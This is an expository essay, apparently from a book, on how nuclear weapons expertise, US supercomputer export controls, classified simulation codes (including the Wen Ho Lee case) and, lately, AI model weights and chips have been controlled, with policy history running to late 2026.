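The CEA calls training and certifying experts the main difficulty for a country deprived of nuclear tests, and remarks that people rarely mention it. In its view, the hard part of simulation is choosing sensibly among the models, equations and physical data that go into it, not getting a result. Confidence in the French deterrent ultimately depends on the people who can make these choices well.

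Experienced engineers teach that skill to apprentices, who then work on laboratory experiments that each resemble one phase of a weapon's operation. The CEA uses its Laser Mégajoule and the Epure X-ray facility first to train them and then to qualify them as designers. This keeps an important part of the old system, because an experiment can still prove a young physicist wrong.

Experiments can check a new designer's judgement about separate phases of a weapon's operation, but not about the whole weapon at once. A new designer may predict each phase well and still misjudge how an error in one will affect the next. Designers in the testing years had several successful full tests behind them. A new designer's judgement has been checked only under conditions where experiments were possible, and certifying a whole weapon requires judgement beyond those conditions.

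The laboratories are also running out of teachers with test experience. In 2005 Linton Brooks of NNSA said that everyone still at the American laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service could fit in one bus, according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*. Most of them could have retired the next day. About ten years later a National Academies committee warned that within a decade no staff would have hands-on experience of designing and exploding weapons, as Physics Today's *Weapons scientists need hands-on experience, panel says* reports.

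The dates support the warning. If a designer needs ten years of training, the last Americans to finish before testing stopped in 1992 began around 1982, and someone who was 28 then is about 72 now. Some people with shorter experience will still be working, and retired designers can give advice, but most of today's designers must have learned without a nuclear test of their own.

The committee wanted the laboratories to give their staff more realistic practice but did not recommend full tests. Congressman Jim Cooper asked, "How can you make it real without making it real?" The new weapons now in development partly address this, because they give young designers the experience of taking a warhead from an idea to a factory, which maintaining old ones did not. The laboratories don't lack money either. In Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Tests Have Changed, but They Never Really Stopped*, Gusterson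 remarked of them that "business is booming, even without nuclear testing". People on the new projects will learn to design and to work together, but they won't learn whether the finished weapon would have worked.

### If software supplied some of the judgement

Skill can move from people into equipment. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a common method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine, and their staff need only learn to use it.

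MacKenzie and Spinardi saw tacit knowledge as a major obstacle to putting human skill into intelligent machines. The obstacle was greater when programmers had to spell out the rules. Modern AI systems can learn from examples, so they may pick up skills that no expert could explain, such as the judgement that the designer could not put into his textbook.

How much a system can learn depends on what its examples record. Suppose an inspector has looked at 2,000 worn cables and decided which to replace. Software trained on his decisions might learn to imitate him very well, but to learn whether he was right, it would need to know which cables later broke. PCR provides that kind of feedback cheaply and often, because an attempt usually either works or fails. A weapon that nobody may explode can't provide it, so software could reproduce the last experienced designers' judgement along with any mistakes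 they shared.

Even an imitation of expert judgement could save a newcomer years of trial and error, so a programme might need fewer skilled people. Somebody would still have to do the physical work, and trials can measure how much AI helps with that.

The danger for an established laboratory is that apprentices accept the software's advice before they have developed their own judgement. The laboratory could guard against this by having apprentices predict each experiment's outcome before they consult the software, as designers once did before each test. It could then score the apprentices' and the software's predictions against the measurements.

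## How were powerful computers controlled, and did it work?

From the 1980s the United States required companies to get a licence before selling its fastest computers to countries whose weapons programmes worried it. The controls kept the largest machines away from most of those countries for some years. They worked poorly for smaller machines, because ordinary commercial chips soon exceeded each new limit.

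### What the controls were meant to prevent

Supporters of the controls feared that a state could use a powerful computer to improve its nuclear weapons without testing them, which would also make its progress harder to detect. Senator John Glenn warned in 1989 that a country could acquire an arsenal "without having to take the step of actually exploding" a device, as Johnston (1998) reports in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*. The test-ban treaty gave more countries a reason to want such machines. In 1996 Russian officials asked for American computers, saying they had to keep their stockpile safe and reliable without tests. The United States justified its own stewardship programme in the same way. Critics in Washington thought Russia might use the computers to design new weapons.

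The government relaxed its controls in January 1996 without formally studying which countries would benefit most. A House committee asked the Department of Energy for such a study in December 1997, and the department finished it in June 1998. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the department concluded that the benefit of a powerful computer depended on how complex the weapon was and, more importantly, on whether the country had good, relevant test data.

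| Country | Test experience in mid-1998 | What a powerful computer would add |
|---|---|---|
| China | Dozens of tests, ending in 1996 | Potentially more than for any other country, especially under a test ban |
| India and Pakistan | New data from tests in May 1998 | More than before those tests |
| Russia | Very extensive | Less, though it could raise confidence in the stockpile |
| An emerging nuclear state | None | Little, because it could probably build only simple weapons, for which ordinary computers would do |

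A faster computer helps most when its user has some measurements but can't take any more, which was roughly China's position after it stopped testing. It would help the footbridge engineer less if she had never loaded a bridge, because it couldn't tell her how stiff the deck is, or if she had already tried every load that matters, because she would have little left to calculate.

Controls on computers could therefore do little to stop a first bomb. They made more sense against states that had already tested a weapon and wanted better ones, but even then they restricted the less important of the two ingredients. The Commerce Department told GAO that people at the Department of Energy disagreed about how much computers helped, but GAO found no sign of dissent in the study.

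### From a two-country arrangement to four tiers

Cray Research, an American company, began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s. Once Japanese companies could build them too, the American and Japanese governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate their controls on sales to other countries. Johnston thinks the system worked until the mid-to-late 1980s. There were few supercomputers, they were very large, and they needed constant support from the manufacturer, so a buyer would have struggled to obtain or run one in secret.

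Wider cooperation weakened in the 1990s. During the Cold War, Western governments had restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee whose members could block one another's sales. CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, leaves each decision to the exporting country, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*.

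The American rules measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This is the most the hardware could do, which may be far more than it achieves on a real problem. In the early 1990s the government treated any machine of 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer. President Clinton, who had strong support from the computer industry, raised the limit in his first term and then, in January 1996, introduced a new system that sorted countries into four tiers.

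| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada | Never |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, South Africa and Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related users, and above 7,000 for civilians |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Almost always, with refusal likely |

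The controls were weakest for sales to third-tier countries of machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. A company selling a 5,000-MTOPS machine to Russia needed a licence if the buyer was a weapons laboratory but not if it was a university, and the company itself had to decide which kind of buyer it was dealing with. In a companion report of the same title and date, GAO found that some officials and companies doubted whether exporters had enough information to make that judgement, particularly in China.

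Licences approved for powerful computers fell from 395 in the 1995 budget year to 42 in 1997. Over the same period, recorded exports of these machines to third-tier countries rose from 25 to 171. GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain the whole change, and demand for computers was growing everywhere.

### The study behind the relaxation

The government based the 1996 limits largely on a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, which the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. The three concluded in November 1995 that it was no longer possible to control computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and they expected the same to be true of machines up to 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. They argued that controls below that level would cost too much, burden the industry and lose credibility.

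GAO criticised the study severely, finding no empirical evidence for its claim that the machines were uncontrollable. The study said that companies would struggle to track a model once they had sold enough units, but put that threshold anywhere from 200 to several thousand. It also failed to assess how countries of concern might use the computers, which was part of its assignment. Goodman said that the government did not collect the necessary data. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military users at 2,000 MTOPS when their main source said that machines twice as fast were already beyond control.

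GAO also concluded that third-tier countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, and the few Japanese and European competitors worked under similar controls. China, India and Russia built only small numbers of weaker machines.

William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, replied at a hearing in September 1998 that GAO had probably given "the right answer to the wrong question" (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). He said a weapons programme needed perhaps four, five or ten machines, not a national computer industry to rival IBM's, and that his staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel selling powerful computers. He also showed the senators a new IBM chip, smaller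 than his fingernail, that would exceed 2,000 MTOPS on its own.

As GAO said, the government had relaxed the rules on thin evidence, but Reinsch was right about where the market was going. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many exceeded the limit that had applied to a civilian buyer in Beijing or Moscow in 1996. The limits were not necessarily hopeless in 1996, however. A follow-up study by Goodman and colleagues in 1998 suggested that the government could regain some control by judging each machine by the highest speed to which a buyer could upgrade it.

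### The sales that changed the law

In 1996 Hewlett-Packard and IBM applied to sell computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. GAO's *Export Controls* (1997) reports that the U.S. government returned the applications without acting on them, which in practice blocked the sales. But in February 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian minister of atomic energy, announced that his ministry had American supercomputers.

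Some of the computers came from Silicon Graphics, a Californian company, and he said they were for the weapons laboratory known as Chelyabinsk-70. The company said the Russians had told it the computers were for environmental science, and its head admitted that "we were naïve". But a Commerce Department handbook for exporters listed the laboratory as a nuclear weapons design facility, and the laboratory's own website described its work on nuclear explosives.

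IBM computers also reached Arzamas-16, the laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 17 computers to the laboratory and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The United States had demanded the machines back, but after two years of talks Russia agreed instead to move them to a commercial computing centre that opened in the same town in October 1999.

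American officials discovered a Sun Microsystems computer at a military research institute in Changsha, China. A distributor in Hong Kong had allegedly sold it without a licence, and it went back to the United States in November 1997. Exporters had also sent 77 powerful computers to China without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997. These sales were legal if the buyers were civilians, as the exporters had judged. The press reported that year that China had hundreds of powerful American computers, and that Chinese buyers had bought machines just under the limit and upgraded them. Government agencies told GAO they had no evidence of illegal upgrades, so the larger figure is doubtful.

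Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then had ten days to object. If any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports what happened to the first 938 notices, from February 1998 to March 1999. The agencies let 828 sales go ahead and objected to 101, and the other nine notices were incomplete. The 101 sales became licence applications, of which Commerce approved 16, denied 6 and returned 79 without action. The review blocked 85 proposed sales, or about one in eleven, at least temporarily. Most of the objections concerned possible military or weapons-related users. The disarmament agency alone objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications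 organisations, which its officials said had close ties to the military.

### Was computing a "choke point"?

The Commerce Department argued that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, meaning that a country could make modern weapons without especially powerful computers. Reinsch told the senators that experience, good test data, software skill and manufacturing technique mattered much more. The Defense Department appeared to disagree. Its official list of militarily critical technologies described powerful computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare and important for developing weapons of mass destruction.

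The two positions are compatible, as Reinsch pointed out. A choke point is something a weapons programme cannot do without, while an enabling technology makes the work quicker, cheaper or better. In its study, the Energy Department expected computers to help China considerably but found that a beginner could manage without powerful ones, which supports both positions. If computing is only an enabling technology, a government that withholds it can slow a programme or make its weapons less refined, but is unlikely to stop it.

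The two departments also disagreed less about policy than GAO's contrast suggests. According to Reinsch, the Defense Department itself had recommended the limits that Clinton adopted. He thought the military wanted American computer companies to earn money abroad and spend it on research, because the military depended on their products but supplied less than a tenth of their business. The Defense Department did not send a witness to the hearing, so this is Commerce's account of its reasoning. The Defense Department did say in a letter that it had considered the security risks in 1995. GAO replied that it had seen an analysis of how the United States used such computers, but none of how China or India would.

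Both sides could exaggerate the commercial stakes. An industry-backed council estimated in 1994 that the remaining controls caused American companies to lose $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs. But exporters gave GAO no example of a sale lost because of the 1997 notification rule. McLoughlin and Fergusson calculate that China bought only about 3 per cent of American exports of computers and components in 2004. If the controls were holding sales down, that figure understates the potential market, but the limit was by then 190,000 MTOPS, so they can have affected few buyers.

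### Why the limits kept rising

The government raised the limit for civilian buyers in the third tier five times in six years. From August 2000, the same limit applied to military buyers.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit grew 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. That is slightly faster than the 18 months of Moore's law, so the officials were allowing for computers with more chips as well as faster ones.

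The government often set the limit to match a product. In *Export Controls*, GAO's Harold Johnson (2000) told senators that the 1999 limits for military users were based on the expected speed of computers with four and eight Intel Pentium processors. The 2002 limit matched the speed of a popular server with 32 of Intel's newer Itanium chips. Johnson complained that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the two terms the government used to justify the changes. In his 1999 report to Congress, the president had acknowledged that computers in the newly freed range had important military uses, and that he would have needed to control them if they had been less common.

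A limit set this way is based on what companies sell rather than what a weapons programme can use. Johnson wanted the government to identify which military uses threatened the United States and base its limits on those. That would have made the purpose of the controls clearer, but mass-produced computers would have been no easier to track.

Clusters undermined the measure more fundamentally. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work together on one problem, much as the processors do in the weapons laboratories' own machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit then in force. The controls applied to individual machines, so they could not stop people from building clusters. Livermore warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".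 An Indian facility on the Commerce Department's list of risky buyers was advertising its own cluster design.

Clusters were imperfect substitutes for supercomputers. Los Alamos officials told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to do much of the scheduling and data handling themselves. This would have inconvenienced a national weapons programme but would hardly have stopped it. GAO called the control system "ineffective", and government computer experts and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS was no longer a valid way to decide which computers needed a licence.

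The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2001 that no measure of computer speed would work and that the government should abandon its controls on computers, while the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought controls on software more reliable. President Clinton said shortly before he left office that he favoured ending the controls on computers, but a 1997 law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's provisions.

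### From whole computers to chips

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which the United States adopted in April 2006. The new measure counts only the high-precision arithmetic typical of scientific calculations, in trillions of operations a second. This count is multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. The American limit for third-tier countries was 0.75, which allowed a computer with ordinary processors to perform up to 2.5 trillion operations a second (2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75). That was about a fortieth of the speed of ASCI Purple, the computer with which the American weapons laboratories had met their goal in 2005.

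This was a better measure of scientific computing, but it had the same weakness, because faster chips would soon overtake any fixed limit. Governments have since raised the limit many times over.

The United States also began to rely more on restricting sales to particular buyers. In February 2015 the Commerce Department limited what could be sold to China's National University of Defense Technology and to supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. It said it believed two Chinese supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, had contributed to work on nuclear explosives. Both contained American chips. The department also refused Intel a licence to supply chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world.

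In October 2022 the department introduced much broader controls on China. Exporters now needed a licence to sell it the most advanced AI chips, certain chipmaking equipment, and parts for any Chinese supercomputer above a stated speed and density. The department cited the use of AI and supercomputers in military planning and in developing weapons of mass destruction. Reinsch had said in 1998 that the discussion "should not be about the box; it should be about the chips", and the new rules partly followed that advice.

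Companies again designed products to fit the limits. The American chipmaker Nvidia sold China a version of its leading AI chip with slower connections to other chips, which kept it just within the 2022 rules. In October 2023 the department replaced the limit on connection speed with limits on a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to comply. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, and that summer it agreed to grant licences in return for a share of the revenue.

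In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration brought back country tiers, issuing a rule that sorted countries into three groups for AI chips and added controls on the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, just before most of its requirements were due to take effect.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging licence applications to export chips to China on their merits, for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such applications, and it continued to do so for more powerful chips. As in 1999, the government raised the limit once companies had something faster to sell at home, but this time it still required individual licences for the chips it was releasing.

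### Denial, delay and information

The controls worked best at denying access to the largest machines. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies exported 50 computers above 13,000 MTOPS to first-tier countries, five to the second tier and one to the third. Some of that gap must reflect what poorer countries could afford. But Reinsch, who had good reason to play down the controls, agreed that Cold War controls had helped keep the Soviets from getting big machines that needed extensive support. He said they had failed with computers that companies sold cheaply by the thousand.

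Even blocking a sale did not always deny the buyer much computing power. After an objection, some exporters withdrew their applications and supplied machines just below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

Any delay the controls caused is harder to judge, because nobody knows what a programme would have done with the computer it could not buy. Cray applied to sell India a supercomputer in 1990, and the deal collapsed in 1993 after a long review. By then India had built its own and was marketing it in competition with Cray. American business groups called the case "a horror story". Supporters of the controls replied that the wait had postponed India's secret work on nuclear weapons.

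The Energy Department's study casts some doubt on that reply. If test data mattered more than computing, a supercomputer would have helped India less in the early 1990s, when it had carried out only one test, than after its tests of May 1998. The refusal probably delayed Indian computing more than Indian weapons. India also remained partly dependent on the United States, because its own supercomputers still used American microprocessors.

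The refusals of 2015 had a similar result. China finished upgrading Tianhe-2 about two years later than planned, using processors of its own design. In June 2016, another Chinese supercomputer with Chinese processors, Sunway TaihuLight, became the fastest in the world. Its designers had been developing such chips for years before the American refusals, which gave China another reason to fund more of them. The refusals' effect on Chinese weapons is unknown.

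The controls also let the government see who was buying, even when it did not block the sale. The notification rule gave five agencies the name of each proposed buyer before the computer left the country. This usually delayed the export by ten days. Nine of the sales the agencies objected to were to buyers who had already received powerful computers without a licence. Under the earlier rules, companies reported sales afterwards, and some listed only the reseller. One company told GAO that its computers went on to "other, unknown end users".

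This information depended on honest buyers and careful sellers. Gary Milhollin, a leading critic of the relaxed rules, told Congress that the government learned about the Russian sales because a minister boasted of them. Inspections were supposed to catch such cases. In the first year after the 1997 law, Commerce completed checks on 104 of the 390 computers it had to visit and found nothing wrong. An unfinished check revealed that a distributor had apparently sold two others to a military user. Of the 286 computers still unchecked, 187 were in China, which did not allow visits until June 1998.

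A visit could confirm where a computer was, but not what it was calculating. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that users could easily hide their calculations, and that the visiting officials had no special training to detect this. Reinsch thought the visits still revealed a good deal, but he objected to the legal requirement that his staff visit every machine, including those that a trusted manufacturer had just repaired. By January 2002 the backlog had reached about 700 computers, some of which were by then too slow to need controls.

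## How were simulation codes and test data controlled?

The United States kept its weapons codes and test records secret, and it required exporters to get licences for less sensitive software with both civilian and weapons uses. These rules could deter and punish people who copied or disclosed the material, but they could not get a copy back.

Test data was especially worth protecting because it helped a weapons programme more than a fast computer did, as the Energy Department had found. Few countries have such data, and McLoughlin and Fergusson note that these countries guard it closely.

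### Secrets, exports and conversations

The strictest rules come from the US Atomic Energy Act, whose category of Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to generate energy. Information falls into this category because of its subject, regardless of who wrote it, so when the three young physicists at Livermore designed a bomb from library sources, their design was secret from the start. Information stays in the category until the government declassifies it.

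Classification covers speech as well as documents. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report on suspected nuclear espionage, describes the case of Peter Lee, an American physicist who admitted in 1997 that he had told nuclear scientists in China in 1985 about his classified laser research at Los Alamos and about problems in American simulations of nuclear tests. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage, partly because the energy secretary had declassified the laser work in 1993. The court sentenced him to a year in a halfway house.

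Most software with weapons uses also has civilian ones, so the government controls it through export law. The Commerce Department keeps a list of dual-use goods, software and technical information, and an item's place on the list determines which countries it can go to without a licence. Johnston explains that since 1990 the department has also been able to tell an individual exporter that it needs a licence because the buyer may be working on weapons. Software that its owner has published is generally exempt.

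If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code (the version of a program that people write and can read) to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, even if nothing is sent abroad. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay about a recent dispute over an AI model, quotes the rule.

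Suppose the footbridge engineer's code were on the control list. Under the rule on deemed exports, letting a visiting Brazilian colleague study the source code at her desk in Chicago would count as exporting it to Brazil. The rule doesn't cover object code, the version that a computer runs, so she could give him that without exporting it. This exemption applies even though he might, slowly and with difficulty, work backwards from the object code to something like the original.

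| Rule | What it covers | What it restricts | Does publication end the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Data on nuclear weapons and nuclear materials | Disclosure to anyone without clearance and a need to know | No, only declassification does |
| Export licensing | Listed dual-use software and technical information | Sending it to certain countries or users | Generally yes |
| Deemed-export rule | Controlled technology and source code | Releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States | Generally yes |

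### Listed software and licensed users

Governments have used two quite different methods to control software that they do not want to make secret. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries to limit the spread of missiles, includes on its control list software "specially designed" for modelling, simulating or integrating the design of the missiles and other systems it restricts. This software is in the less sensitive of the regime's two categories, so each government decides on exports case by case, under its own law.

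Because that entry covers only "specially designed" software, a government can stop the sale of a program written for missiles without burdening every company that sells general engineering software. A skilled team could still use a general program for some of the same calculations. The drafters presumably accepted this gap because general engineering software has far too many honest users to license one by one.

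Some scientific codes have a distributor that licenses users one by one. MCNP, a program from Los Alamos that calculates how radiation travels through matter, is a standard tool for designing reactor shielding and checking radiotherapy doses. Keeping it secret would deprive hospitals and universities of it, so a centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee reviews each request and gives approved applicants a licence for one named user, who may not pass the code on.

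This method relies on the user's honesty, because a licensed copy is as easy to duplicate as any other file. It does give the distributor a record of who has the code and a way to refuse updates to anyone who breaks the terms. Its value also depends on whether people can get similar software elsewhere. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, leads development of Geant4, a toolkit that anyone can download and that serves many of the same civilian purposes.

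### The Los Alamos tapes

The best-known failure to protect weapons codes involved Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist who was authorized to use them. He worked in X-Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs nuclear weapons. In 1995 American intelligence suspected that China had obtained secrets about the W88 warhead, and investigators came to focus on Lee. The energy secretary dismissed him in March 1999 for security violations. Investigators discovered only afterward that he had been copying files.

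The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) sets out the government's case that, between 1993 and 1997, Wen Ho Lee gathered weapons codes and the data needed to run them, moved them from the laboratory's secure computers to an unclassified network accessible from the internet, and copied them onto portable tapes. *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case* puts the total at 806 megabytes, the equivalent of about 400,000 pages, copied in nearly 40 hours spread over 70 days. The collection would have filled little more than one compact disc. Investigators recovered three of the ten tapes.

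In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts. The Congressional Record (2000) lists 39 counts under the Atomic Energy Act of mishandling Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States and help a foreign nation, ten counts of unlawfully obtaining defence information and ten of unlawfully keeping it. He spent 278 days in pretrial detention, mostly in solitary confinement.

He admitted much less. In *Factual Basis for Plea of Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, Lee (2000) said that in 1994 he had used an unsecure computer to download one file onto one tape, which he kept even though he knew he was not allowed to have it outside X-Division. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information, and the government dropped the other 58 counts, including every charge under the Atomic Energy Act. The judge, James Parker, told him he had been "terribly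 wronged" by the conditions of his detention and said that the executive branch had misled the court.

The government never showed that Lee had given the tapes to anyone and never charged him with espionage. The FBI also found no evidence that he had a part in the loss of the W88 secrets, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). Lee swore that he had meant no harm and had not let the files fall into the wrong hands. He later told investigators that he had thrown the missing tapes away, and the FBI dug through a landfill but did not find them.

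His lawyers also argued that officials had singled him out because he was ethnically Chinese, and the laboratory's former head of counterintelligence agreed. The subcommittee rejected the claim, pointing to earlier suspicions based on Lee's own conduct. No court settled the question. Judge Parker noted that the government had made its deal shortly before it would have had to give him many documents on the subject.

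### How valuable were the files?

Experts disagreed about how much harm the loss of the tapes could do. Stephen Younger, who ran the weapons programme at Los Alamos, testified that in the wrong hands the files could "change the global strategic balance". Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, disputed the government's account. John Richter, another weapons scientist, testified that 99 per cent of the information was unclassified. He later said that the figure applied to the codes but not to the data on materials, and that losing the tapes would be "marginally harmful, at worst".

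The files' legal status was unclear. The Congressional Research Service says they were not classified when Lee copied them, while Freeh said that many were highly classified. The laboratory's label for the files, Protect As Restricted Data, helps reconcile the two accounts. It was meant for large volumes of computer output "not readily recognized as classified or unclassified". Staff had to protect such files, but nobody had reviewed them to decide what was classified. By the time of the hearings, the government was calling the material Secret, one level below Top Secret. Under questioning by defence lawyers, a government witness agreed that Secret documents could be sent by registered mail.

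Richter's 99 per cent is a poor measure of value in any case. Nearly all of the footbridge engineer's code might be textbook mechanics, with one short file giving the stiffness she had measured on the real bridge. A competitor could write the mechanics himself, so he would want the short file. A collection of files can also be worth more than the same files separately. Paul Robinson, the head of Sandia, testified that Lee had arranged the files so that each code would find the data it needed.

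The defence made a good argument that the codes contained flaws and were hard to use without manuals that were not on the tapes. Younger himself had said that the files were dangerous when combined with someone who knew how to use them. That condition matters a great deal if weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. A programme with experienced designers could have learned much from the tapes. It is harder to believe the government's further claim that the tapes would give a group without such designers an immediate ability to design a credible weapon. The subcommittee thought the government's witnesses had the stronger arguments overall, but no jury heard those arguments.

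### Why the government settled

The subcommittee thought the government would probably have won a conviction at trial. But the government had reason to avoid a trial, because prosecutors might have had to discuss in open court the codes Lee was accused of copying. Lee's lawyers wanted to show that the codes were flawed and that much of the material was already public, and Judge Parker ruled that such evidence was relevant. The law lets the government substitute an unclassified summary for classified evidence, but only if the judge finds it adequate, and Parker's early rulings had gone against the prosecution.

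The other reason for the plea was the missing tapes. *Statement of Attorney General Janet Reno* (2000) called the plea the best chance of finding out where they were and who had seen them. Freeh said that learning what had happened to the tapes would protect the country more than convicting Lee. The deal therefore required Lee to answer questions under oath and take a polygraph test.

Files are harder to control than computers. When IBM computers reached a Russian weapons laboratory, American officials knew where they were and eventually got them moved. The computers were also becoming obsolete, which files do not do in the same way. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nobody notices a loss, and finding a tape does not prove that nobody has copied it. Even if the FBI had recovered all ten of Lee's tapes, it would have had to rely largely on his word that there were no others.

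Protection therefore has to work before or during copying, and Los Alamos and the FBI missed several chances. In 1994 the government received credible information that Lee had helped Chinese scientists with computer codes, but nobody examined his computer. In 1997 the Justice Department rejected an FBI request for surveillance that could have exposed the downloads. Lee said the tapes were still in his office on 23 December 1998, the day contractors wrongly reported that he had passed a polygraph test. The subcommittee concluded that it was "a matter of mere luck" if the files had not reached the wrong hands.

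### Model weights

AI companies now face the same problem with model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The weights and the model's design together make up the whole working system. A thief who copied weapons codes would still need expertise to use them, whereas someone who copied the weights of a modern AI model would need suitable computers and some engineering skill to start asking it questions in plain language.

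An AI model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, about 1,240 times as much data as Lee copied. That size makes a theft easier to spot if someone is watching the network, but it does little to prevent it, because a connection of one gigabit a second could transfer the file in a little over two hours.

The United States announced its first general control on AI model weights on 13 January 2025, in the rule that also sorted countries into tiers for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) said the control covered "certain closed" model weights, meaning those the developer had not published. This followed the usual logic of export law, since a licence can do little to restrict a file that anyone can download. It also meant that a company could avoid the control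 by publishing its model.

The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date given in Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), but the rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 and noted that it had "never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule also deleted the control-list entry for model weights. No company ever had to apply for a licence under the old rule, so nobody can say whether licensing would have kept weights out of the wrong hands.

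The government took a much more drastic step on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the company shut the models down for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. Anthropic's public statement, quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026), said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

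Reddie (2026) reported that late in June the department let trusted partners use Mythos 5, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The department ended the directive altogether on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The legal question behind the order is whether using a model counts as receiving it. A customer gets answers from the model but never sees its weights. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology, because the department said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as one. The answer is probably different for an employee who handles the weights directly.

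The government's best argument is distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories do this. But the essay compares distillation to working backwards from object code, which the deemed-export rule tolerates. That is a fair reading of the rule, but it doesn't show how much a rival can extract, which could be far more from an AI model than from an ordinary program. A company that sued over the order on 23 June made a similar legal argument.

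As of December 2026, the control list has no entry for model weights. The department can still write to a particular company and require it to get a licence, using much the same power it acquired in 1990 for suspicious buyers. The November rule deals mainly with computing power, and requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that will rent large amounts of it to Chinese companies.

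A developer that hosts its model can cut off customers and record what each one asks, a kind of control that Los Alamos lost over its files. The developer loses this control once it publishes the model's weights. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that monitoring, revocation and screening all assume that the developer still runs the model. Developers have tried to make published weights harder to retrain for dangerous purposes, but informed attackers have partly defeated these methods.

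### Sensitive biological data

Weapons scientists could keep their test data secret from the start. Biologists have mostly published theirs, because their field depends on public databases of genes and proteins. Some of this data can train AI models that might help someone make a dangerous organism, so researchers have begun to ask whether a small part of it should be restricted.

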